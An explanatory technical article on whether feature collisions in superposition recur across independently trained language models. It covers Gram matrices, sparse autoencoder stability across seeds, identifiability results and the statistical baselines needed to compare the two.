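# Do the Same Feature Collisions in Superposition Recur Across Independently Trained Language Models?

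## What is a feature collision in superposition?

A feature collision is a pair of concepts whose representations in a neural network overlap, so that the presence of one changes the value the network holds for the other. Collisions arise because a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. They help explain why a model's internals are hard to interpret, and why an edit aimed at one concept can disturb another, seemingly unrelated one.

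### Activations, neurons and features

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one position in such a list and "activation" to mean the number at that position for a given input. The whole list is a vector in activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

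A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "mentions a city" or "is written in French". Most work assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all features present in the input, each multiplied by that feature's strength. One reads a feature back by taking the inner product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this picture as a useful approximation. Adding a feature's direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way, but some features do not fit on one line. For example, models tend to arrange the months of the year in a circle.

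A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so the width of a layer would cap the number of features if each needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes how their number can grow exponentially with the width. However, these directions must overlap somewhat. By a classical result called the Welch bound, among *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, at least one pair must have an inner product with an absolute value of at least √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))). For 4,096 features in a layer of 512 neurons, this is about 0.04. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable but can be slight, and the bound does not determine which features overlap.

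### Three features in a plane

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. Three features share a layer with two neurons. Call them *city*, *French* and *dog*, and give them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be:

- *city*: (1, 0)
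- *French*: (−1/2, √3/2)
- *dog*: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. An English sentence that mentions a city and no dog activates *city* alone, say with value 1, so the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading along the three directions gives 1 for *city* and −0.5 for each of the others. Those two readings should be zero, since the sentence contains neither French nor a dog, and their difference from zero is called interference. The interference does no harm here, because networks commonly pass such readings through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest unchanged. After the ReLU, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct, and they would be correct for any strength of *city*.

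A French sentence that mentions a city activates two features at once, so the activation vector is the sum of their directions, (1/2, √3/2). The *city* and *French* readings each get 1 from their own feature and −0.5 from the other, so both come out at 0.5, half their true value. The *dog* reading gets −0.5 from each feature and falls to −1. The ReLU sets the *dog* reading to 0 but cannot restore the other two to 1.

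| Features present, each with value 1 | Readings (*city*, *French*, *dog*) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| *city* | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *city*, *French* | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| *city*, *French*, *dog* | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Unequal strengths make the interference worse. If *city* has value 1 and *French* only 0.4, the reading for *French* is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the ReLU outputs zero even though the feature is present. When all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the sentence produces the same activation vector as one with none of them.

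Some of this damage comes from the simple readout and some from the packing itself. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same arrangement with red, green and blue in place of the three features. If at most two colours are mixed, each point of the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture, so a more elaborate decoder could recover both amounts. If all three can be mixed, no decoder can reliably recover the amounts, because different mixtures can land on the same point. For example, a dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue.

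### Why sparsity makes the overlap affordable

Most features are absent from most text. Suppose each of the three features above occurs independently in 1% of inputs. Two or more then occur together in about 0.03% of inputs, which is roughly 1% of the inputs that contain any of the three. In the other 99%, the ReLU's output is exactly correct.

Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off exactly for two features that share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Each feature is present with probability *p* and otherwise absent. A ReLU readout fails only when both are present, so the expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as absent gives an error of *p*. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and at *p* = 1% its error is one fiftieth as large. The ReLU is essential, because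 the best readout without one leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

Networks can learn such arrangements in training without being told to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks stored extra ones at overlapping angles, and equally important features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Negative overlaps caused the least error, since the ReLU removes them whenever only one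 feature is active. A small negative constant added before the ReLU can also cancel slight positive overlaps, though it slightly lowers the outputs for active features.

In these toy networks, the experimenters chose the features and could inspect every direction. Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model, so Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in such models a hypothesis, though one with considerable indirect support.

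### A polysemantic neuron is something else

Part of that support comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons faceted rather than polysemantic, because its triggers share a meaning, but acknowledges that the line between the two is subjective.

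Superposition produces polysemantic neurons. In the three-feature example, the first neuron receives 1 from *city* and −0.5 from each of the others, so it responds to all three. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues. For example, if two features in a plane each lie on their own neuron axis and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the inner product of the directions is still zero, so the features don't collide and each can be read back perfectly. The neurons mix the features only because the feature directions no longer line up with the neuron axes.

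The role of those axes varies across the model. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, some blocks apply a ReLU or a similar function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation there. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. No operation in it treats the axes differently from other directions, and features may lie at any angle to them.

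Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons with mixed meanings. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training on next-token prediction favors the mixture. Shi and colleagues describe small models with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, where random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. A neuron that two models both use for citations and Korean would therefore be weak evidence of a shared collision, and the evidence has to come from the features' directions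 instead.

### The Gram matrix and cosine interference

The Gram matrix is a table of the inner products of all pairs of feature directions, with a row and a column for each feature. If *W* is the matrix whose columns are the directions, the Gram matrix is *W*ᵀ*W*. When all directions have length 1, each entry is the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The table for *city*, *French* and *dog* has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Rotating all the directions together leaves every entry unchanged, so the table, unlike a count of polysemantic neurons, does not depend on the choice of axes.

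The cosine is also the usual measure of interference. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) defines the interference between two features as their cosine. When a feature is read out along its own direction, the reading before any ReLU equals the feature's own value plus the values of all other features present, each multiplied by its cosine with the first. A row of the Gram matrix therefore shows which features can disturb a given feature, and by how much. Later layers of a trained model may read along a somewhat different direction, in which case the interference can be larger or smaller than the cosine suggests.

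Almost no pair of features in a real model has a cosine similarity of exactly zero, so a useful list of collisions needs a threshold. Even 4,096 features make about 8.4 million pairs. Some overlaps reflect relations between features rather than accidents of crowding. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" can help a network reconstruct both, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models use alignment between features to encode relations between them. Collisions are puzzling when the features have no apparent relation.

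### How a sparse autoencoder estimates the directions

To fill in a Gram matrix for a language model one first needs the directions, and the most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small separate network, trained on activation vectors recorded from the language model while that model processes text. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes a value for each of a large number of learned units, called latents, using a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those values:

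rebuilt vector = constant + (value of latent 1 × column 1) + (value of latent 2 × column 2) + …

Each decoder column has as many entries as the activation vector. The SAE adds this column to the reconstruction when the corresponding latent is active. Rescaled to length 1, the column serves as the estimate of that feature's direction. The pairwise inner products of the rescaled columns form the estimated Gram matrix.

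Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the latents' values. The penalty drives most values to zero, so the SAE must reconstruct each activation vector from a few of its many columns. Shrinking the values and lengthening the columns to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers either fix the columns' length or include it in the penalty.

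Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of their small model, using 8 billion recorded vectors, and studied one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. Many of the four-way neuron's neighbours in that dictionary each responded to one recognisable thing. About eight months later, the same group at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Latents are estimates, so some of the overlap between two decoder columns may come from the SAE rather than the language model.

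### A property of language or of one training run?

A network that has to fit four features into a plane can arrange them as two opposite pairs, with the pairs at right angles. *City* can be opposite *French*, *dog*, or the fourth feature. If all four features are equally common, equally important and independent of one another, the three arrangements work equally well, and which one a network learns depends only on the random starting point of training. Two networks trained from different seeds could then represent the same four features equally accurately but have different collisions. In real text, some features are more common than others and some often occur together, which could push every training run towards the same pairs.

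Researchers have long asked whether separately trained models converge. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this idea, in which models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations become alike, and they find less support for the strong form. Whether collisions recur is a narrower question, since two models could share every feature but differ in which ones interfere. The list of colliding pairs might be a property of language, which any model trained on enough text would reproduce, or it might be specific to one training run.

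## What would count as the same collision in two models?

Suppose two models both represent "mentions a city" and "is written in French", and someone reports that these features collide in each. The report could rest on any of three findings, and two models can show one without showing another. First, one neuron in each model may respond to both features. Second, the two feature directions may form the same angle in each model, so that both Gram matrices have the same entry for the pair. Third, steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, may have the same side effect in both models. For example, adding the *city* direction may lower the reading for *French* by the same amount in each.

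### A rotation changes the neurons and keeps the cosines

Rotating the three directions for *city*, *French* and *dog* from the earlier example by 30 degrees leaves the cosine between each pair at −0.5 but changes which features each neuron responds to. *City* moves from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5), *French* to (−0.87, 0.5) and *dog* to (0, −1). The first neuron, which responded to all three features, no longer responds to *dog*, and the second, which did not respond to *city*, now responds to all three.

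This holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, so the inner product of *Qu* and *Qv* is *u*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qv* = *u*ᵀ*v*. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the model's outputs stay the same too. This works in the residual stream, but not in a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes each released model as using one of many equivalent coordinate frames, so any comparison that depends on coordinates needs an explicit alignment first. Finding out how close trained models come to differing only by a rotation requires measurement.

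### A stretch changes the cosines and can keep the side effects

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so they do not collide by the standard of the Gram matrix. Doubling the first axis turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is now 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, which is a strong collision by the same standard.

The stretch need not change the model's computation. Before it, a later layer could recover the two features exactly with the readout vectors (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). After it, the layer can do so with (1/4, 1/2) and (1/4, −1/2). The first of these gives 1 for (2, 1) and 0 for (2, −1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. When an invertible matrix *A* transforms the activations, multiplying feature directions by *A* and readouts by the inverse transpose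 of *A* keeps every reading the same. The transformation preserves all cosines only if *A* is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale.

Shi and colleagues distinguish the Gram matrix *W*ᵀ*W* from a second table, *V*ᵀ*W*, which lists the overlaps between the readout directions *V* and the feature directions. The second table determines how much one feature leaks into the reading of another. The two tables are the same when each feature is read out along its own direction, but they differ in the stretched example. There, steering along the first direction leaves the model's own reading of the second feature at zero, but changes the reading from a researcher's probe that uses the second direction rescaled to length 1.

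| Standard | After a rotation | After doubling one axis, with adjusted readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron mixture | changed | same, apart from scale |
| Cosine | same | changed |
| Side effect on the model's own readings | same | same |

It also matters where in the model one measures. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, compares two kinds of vectors, queries and keys, only through their inner products. The weights can therefore apply any invertible linear map to the queries and cancel it with a corresponding map on the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes. This particular freedom does not affect the residual stream, so angles are safer to compare there.

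### What equal outputs guarantee

The last step of a language model allows the same stretching. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of that token's vector and a vector for the text so far, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix and every text vector by its inverse transpose without changing any score. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one such matrix to another, or to treat the ordinary inner product as the right one for measuring angles.

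Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models of the same width *d* give identical probabilities for every text, then one model's text vectors equal the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix, which is the same for every text. The proof starts from the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, which is the same in both models. Taking logarithms shows that the difference between the two token vectors has the same inner product with the text vector in both models. This gives one linear equation for each pair of tokens. The proof requires *d* pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, so that the equations can be solved for one model's text vector in terms of the other's.

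The condition, called diversity, requires enough varied tokens to span the space. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-2 meets it easily because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than its width. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the condition and allow the models to have different widths. The linear map then connects only the parts of the two spaces that affect the output. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. A typical one is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel but can change angles.

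The same pair of features can therefore have a cosine of 0 in one model and 0.6 in another, even if the two models have identical outputs. Their Gram matrices cannot differ arbitrarily, though. The directions of *city*, *French* and *dog* add up to zero, and they still do after any linear map, so no such map can make the three mutually orthogonal. A linear map also has far fewer free parameters than a large dictionary has pairs of features. In a layer of width 512, the map's effect on inner products depends on the 131,328 independent entries of the symmetric matrix *A*ᵀ*A*, while a dictionary of 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs. If one linear map related all the features of two models, it could change any single cosine considerably but could not set all the cosines independently.

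### When outputs are only similar

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, and the guarantee can fail even when their outputs are nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the usual training loss. They constructed pairs of models whose text vectors form clusters, and permuted the clusters and the matching token vectors in the second model. As they lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18, both models became more confident and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The two models' text vectors still had almost no linear relation, with a mean correlation of about 0.001, where 1 means a perfect linear relation.

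They found a similar rearrangement in practice when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and forced each network to represent the images in two dimensions. "Truck" and "automobile" were consistently neighbours, but the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one training run and between automobile and horse in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, though their predictions differed considerably. Two dimensions leave very little room for ten classes, and clusters of images are not feature directions, so we can infer little from this example about how often such rearrangements occur in language models. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

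*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of output similarity. It compares the models' logits, the scores before the softmax, so that differences on very unlikely tokens count as well. If the logits are close enough, the final representations must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no token's probability falls below some minimum, and even then the bound is loose. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the paper's formula multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million. Even the stricter guarantee covers only linear similarity, so the angles can still differ between the models.

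### Earlier layers and other inner products

These theorems cover only the last layer, whereas most work on features concerns earlier layers, which can be even less constrained. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in purely linear networks, the weights and hidden representations can drift continuously while the output stays fixed. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful result. If the later layers barely distort distances, two models with the same outputs have nearly the same intermediate representations up to a rotation, reflection or shift, so cosines between directions would be nearly preserved. The permitted error grows with √(2*L* + *L*²), where *L* is the largest relative distortion. This factor is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%, and the paper acknowledges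 that the condition is difficult to test.

One could also replace the ordinary inner product with a better-justified one. Park and colleagues propose a "causal" inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman, have orthogonal directions. They estimate it from the covariance of the token vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal by this measure. Some exceptions made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with several language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. However, their derivation leaves one free number per dimension, which they set by convention.

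The choice of inner product can affect which features an SAE learns. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on token vectors with and without the corresponding change of geometry learned completely different features, and that those learned without it had no coherent meaning. However, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour the ordinary inner product even though the training objective does not, so that independent concepts end up almost orthogonal.

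Two models can therefore behave identically without having the same collisions. If the same cosines recur across models, something beyond the outputs must have produced them, such as the training procedure or the architecture. Yao and colleagues conclude that a geometric finding from one model describes only that training run until someone shows that it is stable across seeds.

### How large a cosine arises by chance?

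Recurrence is only interesting if the overlaps exceed what random directions would give. If we rotate two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions so that the first lies along an axis, their cosine is the second vector's entry on that axis. The squares of the second vector's *d* entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*, about 0.044 for *d* = 512.

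A cosine of 0.4 is about nine standard deviations above the mean for random directions. Among the 8.4 million pairs of 4,096 random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.23, and the chance of even one above 0.4 is negligible, so a pair above 0.4 needs an explanation other than chance. A threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.13, would be far too lenient because roughly 20,000 random pairs would pass it. Near-zero cosines are not evidence of careful arrangement. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the kind of orthogonality found by Park and colleagues occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not.

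A large cosine may have an uninteresting cause, however, because real feature directions do not spread evenly over the space and may share a mean direction. If every direction has a component of 0.6 along one common axis, the cosines centre on 0.6² = 0.36 instead of 0, and their standard deviation shrinks to about 0.028. A cosine of 0.4 is then only 1.4 standard deviations above average. Subtracting the mean direction before computing cosines removes this effect.

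The directions may also occupy only a small part of the space. If they lie in a 25-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 1/√25 = 0.2, and about 4% of all pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.4 in absolute value by chance. When the directions spread unevenly over many dimensions, one can replace *d* with an estimate of the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of their variances along the principal axes divided by the sum of the squared variances.

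### Why a count of shared pairs needs shuffled matches

Comparing two Gram matrices entry by entry requires deciding which feature of one model corresponds to which feature of the other. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, point out that relabelling the features reorders the entries of the matrix but leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. Comparing eigenvalues would therefore avoid the matching problem, but it cannot show whether the same features collide in both models. If four features in a plane form two opposite pairs, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0 whether *city* lies opposite *French* or opposite *dog*.

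Once the features are matched, some shared collisions will appear by chance. If each model has 20,000 colliding pairs among 8.4 million, two unrelated lists would have about 48 pairs in common. A better way to estimate this baseline is to randomly reassign the second model's features to the first model's, count the shared pairs again, and repeat this many times. Each reassignment leaves the second model's cosines unchanged, including any effect of a common mean or a low effective dimension, and breaks only the correspondence between features. A real count far above the shuffled counts therefore shows that the overlap depends on which features are matched.

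An unrestricted shuffle can still set the baseline too low. Suppose that in both models all 20,000 collisions fall among the same 400 features, perhaps because those are the most frequent. These features form only 79,800 pairs, so two random lists of 20,000 would share about 5,000 of them, roughly a hundred times the baseline of 48. That overlap would arise because the same features are crowded in both models, even if which of them collide with each other were random. Shuffling only among features of similar frequency, or with similar numbers of collisions, corrects for this.

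Related concepts can also inflate the count of shared pairs. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish structural interference between related concepts, such as the days of the week, from incidental interference between unrelated ones, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. An ordinary shuffle breaks up both kinds, so the shared pairs in excess of the shuffled baseline may all be related concepts. A test of whether unrelated pairs recur has to exclude related pairs or compare pairs of similar relatedness.

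Wrong feature matches hide shared collisions, because a shared collision is detectable only if both of its features are matched correctly. If 70% of matches are right and the errors are independent, only about 49% of shared collisions remain detectable, so a low count may reflect poor matching.

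## How much of a measured collision comes from the measuring tool?

One can compare collisions in two language models by training an SAE on each and matching the latents. If the two lists of colliding pairs differ, the language models may differ, or the SAEs may have broken up similar activations differently. Training two SAEs on the same language model separates these possibilities, because any disagreement must then come from the SAEs.

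### Two SAEs trained on one language model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest latent values for each token and set the rest to zero. They paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B.

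Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAE seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10.

The loss is worse for collisions, because both latents need a match. If matches are independent, a 30% match rate for latents means that 9% of pairs can be matched, and a 42% rate means 18%. The measured share of common collisions could not exceed these figures even between two identical language models.

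A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose match, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Suppose two latents in the first SAE have a cosine of 0.4, and their counterparts in the second SAE are each rotated 46 degrees away from them in a random direction. The expected cosine between the counterparts is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.2. With a collision threshold of 0.4, the pair would usually count as a collision in the first SAE but not in the second.

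### Agreement depends on how one trains the SAE

Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds when they increased the number of latents or *k*, and more when they trained for longer. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the latents' values agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. These results help explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

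The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well using directions that another training run would not produce.

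*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) changed the training objective instead. TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M shared fewer than 2% of their latents across three SAE seeds. Adding a small penalty on the encoder weights raised the shared fraction to about 35% of the latents that stayed active, but roughly 90% of the dictionary became inactive.

The settings also changed the measured interference. Among live latents, the mean absolute cosine between decoder columns was 0.043 at *k* = 40 without the penalty and 0.028 at *k* = 320 with it. Random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions would give about 0.035. The same layer can therefore appear to have either more or less interference than chance, depending on the SAE settings. A comparison of two language models should at least use the same settings for both.

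### Unstable latents share a subspace

A latent that fails to reappear may still belong to a part of activation space that other SAEs also find. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a different seed, 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% in at most 5%. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same result, so the gap between the 75% average and Paulo and Belrose's figure probably comes more from differences in the language models and SAEs than from the matching rule.

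The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens rather than 0.44%, and tended to respond to spelling, for example to words that start with "Tro". Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Longer training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

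The directions of unstable latents were not scattered at random. Their decoder columns had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for stable latents. The main directions of this smaller subspace in one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable latents' directions in another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region but divide it up differently.

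They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known feature directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were spread over the whole space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every SAE seed, but latents for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions in a plane can reproduce the same sums, so the true ones have little advantage in reconstruction error. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, but the experiment doesn't show that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

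More data would not necessarily solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same directions as one trained on all of it, but only under several conditions. One condition is that all optimal solutions have the same directions, apart from their order, and features confined to a plane can violate it.

### Latents in crowded regions recur more often

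Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability that can be measured in a single SAE. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of *k*, and called a latent stable if it had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64 and 56% at *k* = 128, but only 3% at *k* = 256. Most latents at *k* = 256 never fired, and even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

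The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between its decoder column and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents tended to be more stable, although the reverse had been expected because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Firing frequency separates them correctly only 61% of the time.

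Crowding and stability both depend on decoder cosines, so the link between them could be an artefact. A latent in a dense region might have a close match just because many directions lie nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the second SAE's dictionary, which preserves its internal angles but destroys its correspondence with the first. No latent then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the latents with the closest matches as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.

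They also checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The activations of a stable latent and its counterpart had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent in the other SAE. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of latents. These results are evidence against the idea that crowded latents merely match an arbitrary neighbour in a recurring subspace. They are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' result, because a subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions is large enough for unstable latents to lie far apart.

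Crowded latents are by definition those with high cosines to their neighbours, so SAEs find the latents involved in positive collisions more reliably than others. The estimate that only 9% or 18% of pairs survive may therefore be too low for colliding pairs. But matched latents are a biased sample that collides more often than the rest of the dictionary, so a shuffled baseline should reassign latents only among those with a match.

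Crowding measures only positive cosines, so the result does not extend to features that point in nearly opposite directions, a pattern that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues often learned. The three SAEs also received their data in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match. The neighbours that crowd a latent may be close variants of the same concept rather than unrelated concepts.

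### Matched latents can have different effects

Two latents with matching directions and activations may still do different things in the model. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by ablation, subtracting a latent's contribution from the activations and running the remaining layers. The experiments used only two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the results may not carry over to language models.

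Li ablated a latent in one SAE, separately ablated its match in an SAE with a different seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. The pass rates for matched pairs were 12%, 41% and 70% in three combinations of model, layer and SAE width. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

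Pairs passed these tests only if their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, but high cosines were not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above this threshold failed.

Li's formula for the difference at the edited layer shows why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. As a fraction of the first contribution's squared size, the difference is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* measures how similarly the two latents are active across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given *c* and *ρ*, the smallest possible value is 1 − (*cρ*)². With perfectly matching activations and a decoder cosine of 0.7, this is still 0.51. The cosine has to reach about 0.87 before the difference can fall to 25%.

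If we define a collision by its side effects, cosine matching may pair latents that disturb other features differently. A study that uses one language model to predict side effects in a second would have to measure them in the second model too.

### Shared words produce shared neurons

Some overlap comes from the text rather than from the SAE or a lack of space. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a neuron active for both may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separates the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning. It takes 407 ambiguous words from a corpus with human-annotated word meanings and compares neuron activations for pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both, or neither.

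In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa also divided the gap between these two conditions by the full range, which is the gap between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. It was between 0.71 and 0.88 for the token embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent its input. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not just inherited from the embeddings, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the embeddings introduce the overlap and later layers gradually reduce it.

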